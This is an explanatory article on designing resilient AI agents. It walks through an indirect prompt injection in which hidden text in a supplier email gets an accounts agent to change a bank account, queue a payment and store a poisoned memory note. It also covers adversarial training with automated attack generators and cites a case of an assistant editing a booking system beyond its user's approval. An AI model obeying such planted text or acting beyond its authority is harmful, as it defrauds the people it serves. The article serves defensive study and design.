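# Resilience by design for AI agents: robustness, verifiability, runtime detection and secure updates

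## What resilience by design means for an AI agent

An AI agent, or agentic system, is a language model together with tools, memory and software that lets it take actions towards a goal. A chatbot leaves a person to act on its answers, but an agent can send an email, change a database record or prepare a payment itself, so anyone who misleads the model may also get it to act. Resilience by design means building the whole system to resist attacks, alert someone to them, limit the damage and return to normal work afterwards. The practices fall roughly into four groups: adversarial robustness, verifiability, runtime threat detection and secure updates. All four rely on limits to what the agent has authority to do.

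### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. By itself it cannot open a mailbox or move money. Those jobs fall to the harness, the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and stores its state. The two work in a loop:

1. The harness assembles an input from the operator's standing instructions, the task, a description of each available tool and any notes from earlier sessions.
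2. The model produces text. This may be a finished answer or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a named tool with certain values.
3. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the input.
4. The model runs again on the longer input, and so on until it produces a final answer or the harness reaches a set limit.
5. The harness may save some of what happened to memory, for use in later sessions.

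Whatever the model learns about the outside world during a task therefore arrives as more text in the same growing input.

Suppose a company hands an AI agent most of its accounts payable work, which involves checking suppliers' invoices and paying them.

- The agent reads supplier emails and the invoices attached to them, the contracts and purchase orders on file, and the supplier register, which holds each supplier's payment terms and bank account number.
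- It can search the contracts, edit the register, reply to suppliers and add payments to a batch. A clerk releases the batch every afternoon.
- It remembers short notes about each supplier, for instance that one firm always invoices in two parts.

### From a supplier's email to a changed bank account

An attacker writes to the company, posing as its packaging supplier, and attaches a convincing invoice. Below the signature, the attacker adds a paragraph in white text on a white background, which a person would not notice. In it, the attacker claims that the finance department has approved a new bank account for the supplier and that the register must show the new number before the invoice goes through.

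The harness fetches the email and adds its whole text, including the white letters, to the model's input. The model then produces a call to the register tool with the attacker's account number. The call is well formed and the agent has permission to edit the register, so the harness runs it. Over the next turns, the model looks up the contract, finds that the amount matches and adds the payment to the batch. It also saves a note that the supplier has changed banks. That afternoon, the clerk sees a familiar supplier and a correct amount and releases the money.

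This is indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads. The attacker never logged in to anything and no software malfunctioned. The attack also outlives the email. The register and the saved note both carry the false number now, so next month's genuine invoice will pay the attacker too. (Planting false facts or instructions in what an agent stores for later sessions has its own name, memory poisoning.)

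The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a joint guide with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario involving a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker gets in through a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then modifies contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. The guide classes this as a "confused deputy" problem, in which a component with high privileges uses them on behalf of someone who has no right to them.

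### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL, the language of database queries, into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model receives operator instructions and supplier emails as tokens in one sequence and predicts the next token from all of them, so programmers have no equivalent way to make it treat an email as information and never as a command.

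In most current models, developers mark the boundaries between sources with role tags, which show whether a passage comes from the operator, the user, a tool or the model itself. Training teaches the model to give these sources different weight. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how far models rely on these tags internally to identify the source of a text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded a token. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag.

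They then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening with the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The passages in which the model reasoned to itself scored 85 percent as "own reasoning" under their correct tags and 83 percent without any tags. When the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, marking every word as the user's, the same passages still scored 85 percent as reasoning and 2 percent as user text. Style had a similar effect in other models. In three of them, text written in a user's style but placed under a tool tag registered as user text with a probability of roughly 79 to 88 percent. This matters for agents because the model can internally represent an email that sounds like the user much as it would a message from the user.

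One conversation is weak evidence, and a probe shows only what information is present in the activations, which may not be what drives behaviour. Two further results from Ye and colleagues strengthen the evidence that role confusion affects behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a secret file, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the probe measured the least role confusion to 70 percent where it measured the most. When the researchers reworded one type of attack text to keep its argument but remove its imitation of a trusted role, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent.

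Whether the weakness is permanent is disputed. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a preprint, offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible as long as a model represents instructions and data in one shared space. The proof does not rule out making attacks rare, and an architecture that enforces a separation between instructions and data might escape it. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment of this sort, in which two small models of 4 and 7 billion parameters received operator instructions, user input and the model's own output as separate parallel streams. Without any special security training, they resisted injection better than versions trained on the same material in a single stream. This is encouraging, but tests on small models leave open whether a large agent with many tools would gain as much, or keep the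 gain against attacks tuned to the particular defence.

Companies running agents today have to assume that the separation between instructions and data can fail. Delimiters, role labels and written warnings help, but they are not a hard security boundary, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise classes most current separation methods as best-effort heuristics, and adds that data often contains instructions the agent ought to follow. An invoice, for example, normally includes an instruction such as "Please pay within 30 days to the account below." Even a model that labelled every such sentence perfectly would still have to decide which ones to obey, and the labels would not show whether the account number is correct.

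### Resilience and its four goals

If some attacks will get through, a designer needs a goal other than an agent that is never misled, and computer security already has one. *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), Volume 2 of Special Publication 800-160 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines cyber resiliency as the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to adverse conditions, attacks and compromises. It assumes that the adversary "will breach defenses and establish a long-term presence". It also treats resilience as an emergent property of a system, so a designer cannot add it by buying a better component.

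For the accounts-payable agent, the first of the four goals, to anticipate, means knowing that a thief will target the bank details in the register and having a plan in case someone changes them. To withstand means keeping the essential work going during an attack, so that honest suppliers still get paid on time even if some of the agent's functions are off. To recover means restoring the register, the agent's notes and, if possible, the money. Ross and colleagues point out that the hard part is knowing how far to trust what has been restored, and an agent's memory makes this harder because a poisoned note looks like any other. To adapt means changing the process itself, for example by having a clerk telephone the supplier before any new account number takes effect.

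The four goals do not include detection. Ross and colleagues state that a system can withstand an attack nobody has noticed, and many of their techniques work without detecting one. Writers on AI agents give detection more prominence. One short formula in this field is "withstand, detect, recover", which leaves out preparation and adaptation. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a three-day workshop of thirty experts in Valencia, uses a wider list of prevention, preparation, detection, recovery and adaptation.

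The definitions differ partly in how they classify the same things. Ross and colleagues also include prevention, but among their more specific objectives, and they treat anomaly detection as a way to help understand the state of the system. It is more serious that the longer list omits "withstand". A company could prevent most attacks, detect the rest and recover from each, and still have to stop paying suppliers for a week every time. The NIST definition is therefore the better guide for an agent that does daily work, with detection as one means of achieving resilience.

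Jenkins and colleagues add two cautions to the older definition for systems with a learning component. First, an agent that adjusts its behaviour after a mistake may create a new weakness. If the accounts agent saves a note to distrust the packaging supplier, an attacker can use this to stop payments to that supplier. Second, they hold that resilience cannot be purely technical, because people have to notice failures and decide what counts as safe. In the bank-account fraud, the real supplier is most likely to notice and phone to ask where the money is. Both cautions are expert judgements from a workshop, not measurements, but they follow readily from how agents work.

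### Robustness, security, safety and reliability

People often use several related terms to mean resilience. Adversarial robustness, a narrower term, is how well a model keeps behaving as intended on inputs chosen by an attacker. Security is the protection of assets, here money and supplier data, from loss or misuse. Safety concerns harm from any cause, with or without an attacker. Reliability is doing the expected job consistently under expected conditions. An agent that processes ten thousand ordinary invoices without an error is reliable, but that record is little evidence of how it will handle the invoice with white letters at the bottom. Ross and colleagues list security, safety, reliability and resilience as separate aspects of trustworthiness, each with its own engineering discipline.

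The distinction between robustness and resilience causes the most trouble in practice. Imagine an accounts agent whose model obeys a malicious email only once in 10,000 attempts. However, the register overwrites old account numbers without keeping a history, nobody can inspect the agent's notes, and the company has no earlier versions to restore. This agent is very robust but hardly resilient. Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed than the 1 in 10,000 figure suggests. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At one in 10,000, a thousand emails give the attacker about a 10 percent chance, and ten thousand emails about 63 percent. Emails cost almost nothing to send, and an attacker who learns from failures will do better than the formula predicts, because it assumes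 that attempts are independent.

Another agent might use a model that is much easier to manipulate and follows one malicious email in three. This agent can add payments only to accounts already in the register. A request to change an account goes to a clerk, who telephones the supplier on a number from the signed contract. The harness deletes the agent's notes every night. The system is fairly resilient despite its poor model, because attackers constantly manipulate the agent but get no money from it.

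The word "fairly" is needed because the verdict depends on which harms the designer considered. The gullible agent can still reply to suppliers, so a malicious email might get it to reveal a rival's prices, and a backup can't undo that disclosure. If false requests flood the clerk, honest suppliers are paid late, so the system fails to withstand the attack even though nothing is stolen. Frequent failures also tire the people who have to catch them. Robustness therefore still matters in a resilient system, because it determines how often the safeguards behind the model have to work.

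### Where each element meets an attack

Robustness, verifiability, runtime detection and secure updates are convenient categories for grouping practices, not an established standard. Ross and colleagues sort the field by goals, objectives and techniques, and the Australian guide sorts it by designing, developing, deploying and operating an agent. The four categories used here are useful for showing where in an attack each kind of measure can act.

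| Stage of the attack | In the accounts-payable case | Measure that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | The company installs a model, a harness and tools from outside suppliers | Verifiability |
| Hostile text reaches the model | The model processes the email with the hidden paragraph | Adversarial robustness |
| The misled model requests an action | The model calls the register tool with a new account number | Limits on authority |
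| The action takes effect and spreads | The register, the notes and the payment batch carry the false number | Runtime detection |
| After discovery | Staff restore the register, clear the notes and close the gap | Secure updates and recovery |

Verifiability is the degree to which someone can check a claim about a model or system without having to trust its maker. It guards against third-party tampering with the model or harness, and after an incident it helps establish which versions were running. It would not have stopped the bank-account fraud, because even a perfect check would have confirmed that the company was running the model and software it had approved.

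Runtime detection means observing a running agent to find attacks or abnormal behaviour in time to respond. In the example, some hours pass between the change to the register and the release of the batch. An alarm has to come within those hours to prevent the loss, because one the next morning only starts the recovery of the money. Detection is difficult because the detector has to pick out a fraudulent change of a supplier's bank from many honest ones.

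A secure update is a change to a deployed component that takes effect only after the system has checked its origin, integrity and freshness. A fresh update is current, not an old, vulnerable version presented as new. Updates let a company fix the weaknesses the attack exposed, but attackers can also use them, since whoever controls the update channel controls the agent. Updates do not undo earlier damage. The attacker's account number stays in the register even after the company installs a model that reads emails more carefully.

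None of the four elements governs the step between robustness and detection. Once the model has requested the change, the request goes through if the agent's permissions allow it. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies and says that when a model's output drives tools, designers should assume the worst that an attacker with direct access to those tools could do. He would put more effort into fixed safeguards outside the model, such as a check on every requested action before it runs, than into keeping hostile text away from it. He also repeats a rule from a public exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has.

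Applied strictly, the rule would have prevented the fraud, because outsiders may not edit the company's supplier register. But outsiders may not add payments to the batch either, so the rule would also prevent most of the work the company bought the agent to do. A model that has just read a stranger's email must still be able to take some actions, and the designer has to choose them knowing that the stranger may be the one requesting them.

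## What governments and industry bodies ask designers to do

Official advice on what to let an agent do is recent, and nearly all of it is voluntary. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) announced the joint guide *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. Industry groups have issued their own principles since 2025, and two EU regulations contain duties that apply to some agents. Governments and industry groups agree that an agent should have few permissions. They say less about updates, and they disagree about how much human approval can achieve.

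### The joint guide, phase by phase

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners divide their advice into design, development, deployment and operation.

At the design stage, developers define the agent's identity and the points at which people can stop it. Each agent gets its own cryptographic keys or certificates, and a registry lists the approved agents. Services reject any agent or key missing from the registry. Developers also set the routes an agent may take through a task and assign different functions to separate agents. In the accounts-payable case, one agent could read supplier emails and pass only an invoice number and an amount to a second agent that prepares payments.

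During development, the agencies recommend training on adversarial examples, filtering inputs for injected instructions and attacking the agent in a sandbox before release. For parts from other suppliers, they want a list of permitted tools and versions, and a software bill of materials (an inventory of a program's components). Because models tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, the agencies also advise developers to write every tool description in one standard format without sales language.

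The advice under the heading "Resilience" also belongs to this phase. It has three items:

- "fail-safe defaults and containment mechanisms that limit the blast radius of unexpected behaviours"
- "data loss prevention controls specifically tuned to AI agent behaviours"
- "versioning and rollback mechanisms to safely revert a system to known-good agent behaviours", for use when the agent becomes unpredictable

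In their advice on deployment, the agencies add that fail-safe defaults should make an uncertain agent stop and pass the matter to a human reviewer. They pair this with graceful degradation, which means that the rest of the agent keeps working when one function fails. The accounts agent needs both, because if any odd email made it stop altogether, an attacker could delay every supplier's payment with one message. A better-designed agent would send the suspicious invoice to a clerk and keep processing the others.

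Operators should give agents narrow access at first, widen it when evaluations go well and take it back after failures. Agents should run in isolated environments and be unable to write to their own logs. Before launch, operators should test their procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent.

During operation, the agencies want a central policy service to check every request and the agent to prove its identity again before each privileged call. The agent should receive credentials for high-impact actions only when it needs them. The agencies also ask for attestation, here meaning cryptographic proof that the agent is running the expected, unmodified code. Monitoring should include tool calls, memory and the model's internal reasoning. A person should approve any request to delete logs, and designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which other actions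 need approval.

### Which tasks count as low risk

The joint guide's most restrictive advice is that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, this would exclude most of what the accounts agent does, since bank details are sensitive and payments are hard to recover. Yet the same guide recommends approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by several agents plus a person for high-stakes ones. Those controls would be unnecessary if every organisation followed the advice. They make most sense as protection for organisations that use agents for more than the agencies advise, or whose agents end up doing riskier work.

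An AI agent can also take a harmful action during a task that few organisations would list as high-risk. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an incident, reported by ABC News on 10 August, in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and could not reverse the removal.

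In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls for research into how to prove deterministically that "low risk" actions really are low risk. He was discussing agents that defend computer networks, where a wrong action can take down a live system, but finance departments have the same problem. The NCSC's framework starts from the risk of each action, and the safest actions to automate are often those that only advise a person.

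*Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a practitioner's cheat sheet, applies the same idea by sorting actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, with a separate level of autonomy for each. "Writing" covers only changes the AI can undo on its own. The accounts agent could therefore read contracts unsupervised but need approval to reply to a supplier or add a payment. Editing the register would count as writing if the register keeps old account numbers. If it overwrites them, the edit is closer to a deletion and should be more tightly controlled. This rule is more practical than a list of low-risk jobs because a designer can check whether an action is reversible.

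### Controls in the Australian security manual

The Australian Signals Directorate has since written much of the joint guide's advice into its catalogue of security controls. Its *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) adds controls for agents under the heading "Excessive agency". An agent should have only the tools, functions and permissions it needs for its purpose. Each agent also needs its own identity and an entry in a register that shows its owner, its credentials and everything it can access.

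Under the Australian control ISM-2157, an agent running a tool should have only those rights that the user who invoked it has and that its current task allows. If a senior clerk who may edit the supplier register asks the agent to file an invoice, the agent may not change an account number, because the filing task does not allow it. This is weaker than the Willison and Bista rule, which caps the agent's privileges at those of the email's author. Under the Australian control, an attacker's email can still trigger anything that the clerk's rights and the task allow.

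Control ISM-2158 deals with the email itself. Under it, designers should treat external content as untrusted throughout processing, even after filters have cleaned it, and prevent it from overriding system instructions, access controls, tool permissions or requirements for human approval. They can do most of this with software outside the model, but they can't fully protect system instructions that way, because no one can yet guarantee that a model will not follow an instruction in an email.

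Control ISM-2126, which the directorate lists under impersonation, is the one that would most directly have stopped the bank-account fraud. It recommends that staff confirm a requester's identity, through a method agreed in advance or an independent trusted channel, before changing banking details or carrying out a financial transaction. A clerk who phoned the packaging supplier would have quickly discovered the fraud. Because the control applies to personnel, a company that gives the task to an agent has to build an equivalent check into the process.

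According to IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*, earlier editions already included measures against prompt injection, and the December 2025 edition added the integrity of models and training data, performance monitoring and output filtering.

The Australian Signals Directorate has also published separate guidance on harnesses. Its *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses* says the harness affects security, governance and operational risk. An earlier update from the directorate lists planning, tool use, output verification and coordination between agents among the harness's functions. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that the directorate called for harness controls and believes prompt injection has no fix. This view is firmer than that of David C, who wrote that a complete fix may never come.

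### Industry principles

The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open, announced three principles in July 2025. Agentic systems should be human-governed and accountable, bounded and resilient, and transparent and verifiable. The principle on resilience includes the advice to "Design for Failure, Not Just Success". Designers choose in advance how each system will fail, according to the risk of its work:

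- It can fail safe, by halting.
- It can degrade gracefully to a few predictable functions.
- It can fail fast, so that an error comes to light before it spreads.

The coalition adds that designers should prepare for Byzantine failures, in which a component keeps running but behaves in unexpected or hostile ways. A misled accounts agent, for example, keeps reconciling invoices and writing tidy notes, so a safeguard triggered only by a crash or an error message would never act.

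On verifiability, the coalition asks for evidence of where models, tools, training data and system prompts came from, and for continuous checks that the system in production is the one the organisation approved. It also wants model makers, agent developers and operators to divide responsibility before anyone selects a model. That is sensible for a company whose agent combines one firm's model with another's harness, because the two firms could otherwise blame each other for a stolen payment.

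*Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a November 2026 guide from the software-security foundation OWASP, covers similar topics for builders and defenders. It addresses architecture, identity and access, runtime protection, the supply chain and assurance testing, for both single agents and groups of agents.

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises more specific advice for companies that already run agents, from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They call default-deny for tool calls, which blocks every call that no rule expressly allows, the most critical pattern in agent security. They also warn against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. The accounts agent has all three, since it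 holds supplier prices, reads strangers' emails and writes replies. Letting it draft replies but having a clerk send them would remove the third and add little work.

### The dispute over human approval

Almost every document relies on a person approving the most dangerous actions. Until September 2026, the Australian manual recommended that AI applications flag actions the organisation defined as risky. It now recommends that they require approval before any sensitive or high-impact action. Rittenhouse and Johnson would also send high-impact actions to a person, however confident the system is.

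The Coalition for Secure AI is more sceptical of human approval. It argues that organisations should not treat approval as a sufficient safeguard, because in practice it slows agents down and produces "control fatigue". Approvers who face too many requests stop examining them, and the safeguard becomes "security theater". The coalition wants people to set the rules and limits, and to step in only for high-risk or unusual events.

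The disagreement is mainly about how many actions need human review, since the coalition also wants review above a risk threshold. The joint guide suggests mandatory approval for "decision-making steps" as one kind of control point, and an agent takes such steps all day. Suppose the accounts agent handles 300 invoices a day and a clerk needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take ten hours, so one clerk would soon be approving invoices without reading them. If only changes to bank details need approval, and ten arrive in a day, the clerk can spend ten minutes on each and still finish in under two hours.

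Fewer approval requests would not prevent every failure. In the bank-account fraud, the clerk approved the payment because the screen showed an account number from the corrupted register, not because of tiredness. An approver needs information that the agent could not have altered, so the phone call matters more than the approval button. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* comes close to this point by recommending a tool that shows the approver the exact action and its evidence. It also predicts that approvers will trust an AI's proposals too readily, and recommends having a second person recheck a sample of approvals and budgeting the hours that reviewing takes.

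None of these documents gives an error rate for human approvers, so the best number of approval requests per day is a guess. But the arguments support a narrower use of approval than the joint guide's broadest wording suggests. Designers should reserve approval for actions that have serious consequences and are hard to reverse, and give the approver an independent way to check them.

### What binding law adds

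Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach and maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. They must also resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and to inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not mention prompt injection, but an email with hidden instructions fits the last description well.

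The Act has no separate category for agents. An agent will normally count as an AI system, but Article 15 binds its provider only if the system is high-risk. The high-risk category covers listed uses such as recruitment and the credit scoring of individuals, as well as safety components of regulated products. Article 15 would therefore cover an agent that screens job applicants, but almost certainly not one that pays packaging suppliers. The duties do not apply yet, because an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

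The EU Cyber Resilience Act goes further on updates. It applies to "products with digital elements", which include software sold on the EU market. Manufacturers must be able to fix vulnerabilities through security updates, which install automatically by default where that suits the product. They must distribute these updates securely, without delay and normally free of charge. They must also support each product for at least five years, unless its expected life is shorter, and draw up a software bill of materials. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and the main requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

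Whether the Act covers an agent depends on how the company obtained it. Agent software that a vendor sells for installation is a product under the Act. A service that runs entirely on the vendor's servers usually is not, unless it is a remote part of such a product. An agent that a company builds for its own use never enters the market, so the company has no manufacturer's duties for it. The Act has no specific rule for a vendor that replaces the model behind an agent, although a new model can change the agent's behaviour more than a patch would.

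The two laws overlap for high-risk AI systems that are also digital products. A system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but its provider still has to show separately that it is accurate and robust.

Outside the EU, official guidance can become nearly binding for public bodies. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* describes a mandatory advisory that directs Australian government entities to the recommendations in the Information Security Manual. Private companies in Australia can still treat the manual as advice.

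### How the documents compare

The table covers the documents that are detailed enough to compare. "In part" means a document deals with some of the element but leaves out a central piece.

| Document | Adversarial robustness | Verifiability | Runtime detection | Secure updates | Limits on authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate, joint guide | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended in part | Recommended |
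| Australian Signals Directorate, manual changes of September 2026 | Recommended in part | Recommended | Recommended in part | Recommended in part | Recommended |
| Coalition for Secure AI, announcement of principles | Recommended in part | Recommended | Recommended | Absent | Recommended |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Required if high-risk | Absent | Required if high-risk | Absent | Absent |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Absent | Required in part | Required in part | Required | Required in part |

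Other articles of the AI Act fill some of the gaps in its row, with duties on technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. The voluntary documents are weakest on secure updates. The joint guide recommends rollback and checking that components are current before building them in. The Australian manual asks developers to pin dependencies to approved versions and to build software so that others can confirm it came from the stated source code. Neither explains how to deliver a signed update to a deployed agent, or how to stop an attacker from using rollback to restore a vulnerable version.

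The publications agree most closely on limits to authority, but they differ on whether one AI model should check another. The joint guide recommends a second agent to validate tasks against policy, and the Coalition for Secure AI wants AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Rittenhouse and Johnson write that "The model is never the control". Their position is safer where money is at stake. The same hidden paragraph may mislead both models, and the joint guide warns that a compromised agent can exploit trust and consensus between agents. A second model may still catch mistakes that a fixed rule would miss, so it can supplement the rule but should not replace it.

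The documents give almost no measurements of how well their recommendations work. The joint guide has no figures on how often any of its practices stops an attack, and it concedes that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". The Coalition for Secure AI bases its warning about approval on what "experience shows", without data. Help Net Security cites numbers, including an IBM finding that organisations with much ungoverned AI use paid $670,000 more per breach on average, but this finding does not show that default-deny or any other control would have reduced the cost.

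Some of the advice, such as limiting an agent's permissions, needs little measurement. An agent without permission to edit the supplier register cannot edit it, provided the software that enforces the permission works. But injection filters, adversarial training, anomaly alarms and human approval each work only some of the time, and a designer needs to know how often to decide how much authority the agent should have.

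## Adversarial robustness of the model

Developers usually measure a model's adversarial robustness by its attack success rate. Depending on the test, this is either the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Either figure should come with a description of the attacker, because a model that resists every attack on an old list may still fail against someone who has a few hours to try new ones.

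### Describing the attacker

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of training against prompt injection, describes an attacker who can plant text in anything the agent's tools return, such as an email or a web page, but can't change the operator's instructions, the user's request, the model or the harness. The attacker knows how the developer hardened the model and can try again after watching what the agent did. An attempt succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

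A thief who targets the accounts-payable agent knows less. They can send many emails but see only the agent's replies, and have to guess which tools it uses. The tester must also decide whether an attack succeeds when the agent calls the register tool, when the account number changes or when the payment is stolen. A test of the model alone should count the call, because everything after it also depends on the harness and on people.

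Tests differ most in whether the attacker can learn. A static attack is a prewritten text that the tester tries once, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the defence. One of the two adaptive methods that He and colleagues used is Tree of Attacks with Pruning. A language model rewrites the hidden instruction, and a second model scores how close the agent came to obeying it. The search continues from the highest-scoring versions for up to 250 attempts per task.

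Static attacks have often made defences look better than they were. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argued that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its rules. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), adaptive attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0 percent.

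A low rate of successful attacks also means little if the agent is no longer useful. An accounts agent that gave up whenever an email contained a command would be very hard to hijack, but it would pay few suppliers. He and colleagues therefore also report the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack and the share it completes during one.

These numbers also help identify models that resist attacks partly because they are less capable. When neither model had any added defence, the stronger adaptive search succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B in 17.5 percent of 40 tasks and against the larger Qwen3.6-27B in 70 percent. But the Llama model completed only 40 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 94 percent for the Qwen model, so some attacks on it may have failed because it couldn't carry out the attacker's task.

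### Training a model to resist

The simplest way to harden a model is to train it on known attacks:

1. The developer runs the model on a clean task and records the correct actions.
2. The developer inserts an attack into one of the tool results.
3. Training makes the recorded actions more probable, even though the attack is now in the input.

The accounts agent would see an invoice email with a hidden request to change the bank account, and learn to look up the contract as it did without the hidden text. In a variant called preference optimisation, the developer trains the model to favour a correct response over a hijacked response to the same input.

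Training a model to copy recorded actions can make it worse at ordinary tasks. After this kind of training, Llama-3.1-8B completed 15 to 16 percent of them, down from 40 percent. The recording doesn't show the model what to do once it departs from the recorded actions, and He et al. suspect that some models learn to stop whenever a text sounds like a command.

Reinforcement learning lets the model act for itself and rewards the outcome. He et al. use the reward *u* × (1 − *a*), where *u* is 1 if the agent finishes the user's task and *a* is 1 if it carries out the attacker's, so the agent earns a point only if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, this preserved more of the ordinary performance than copying did. The reward is still crude, because an agent that ignores the attack but leaves the invoice unfinished gets the same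 zero as one that pays the attacker.

Both methods need thousands of working attacks, and developers now train models to write them. For each goal, an attacking model writes a group of candidate texts, and the developer tries them on the target. Each candidate scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training adjusts the attacking model according to each candidate's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If two of eight candidates succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so the attacking model becomes more likely to write texts like the two that worked.

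OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes testing the company's own browser agent with an automated attacker trained by reinforcement learning. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented a more general attacker, GPT-Red, on 15 July 2026. GPT-Red learns through self-play, training at the same time as a varied group of defending models. OpenAI rewards GPT-Red for causing a genuine failure and the defenders for resisting. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so GPT-Red has to find new ones.

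The test cases included fraudulent payment instructions, according to The Hacker News (2026). It also reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injection. In an example OpenAI published, an attacker disguised an instruction as a diagnostics marker in a file's metadata. GPT-5.1 followed the instruction and sent the location of an internal folder to an outside address, while GPT-5.6 identified it as an injection and ignored it.

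Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source, for instance the operator first, then the user, then anything a tool returns. They create examples in which a lower-ranked source contradicts a higher-ranked one, and train the model to follow the higher-ranked source. If the accounts agent has learned this ranking, it should follow the operator's rule against changing bank details even when an email requests a change.

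OpenAI built such an instruction hierarchy into gpt-oss-20b, the open-weight model on which Ye and colleagues tested role confusion. The stronger of the two adaptive searches in He and colleagues' study still hijacked it in 92.5 percent of the 40 tasks. The study had no copy of the model without the hierarchy for comparison, so the result does not show how much the hierarchy helped. A hierarchy works only if the model can identify the source of a text, and Ye and colleagues found that models often do this by style.

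### Why more training attacks gave a weaker defence

An attacking model earns a reward for any successful attack, new or not. Once it finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can reword that trick for task after task. He et al. tested how this affects a defence.

Researchers ran two published attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the model at least once in 68.75 percent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer did so in 33.39 percent of the tasks and produced 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection of attacks. They tested both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking work, using three kinds of attack that had not appeared in training. Under the most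 successful attack, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was hijacked in 47.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 27.5 percent for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that these percentages represent 19 tasks and 11 tasks. Zorz adds that the researchers chose tasks in which simple attacks had already hijacked the unprotected model, so the rates describe known weak spots. With so few tasks, the 20-percentage-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, and chance could plausibly explain it.

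He and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B and with the method of copying recorded actions. PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four combinations, but by only one task in one of them and two tasks in another. In the fourth, it gave the better defence by one task.

A further experiment makes repetition a more convincing explanation. The researchers built their own generator, which earns an extra reward for new tricks:

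1. A language model explains how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers.
2. A program converts the explanations into vectors and searches for a small set of basic tricks that can be combined to reproduce them.
3. Another language model grades how fully the known tricks explain a new attack. The grade *E* runs from 0 to 1.
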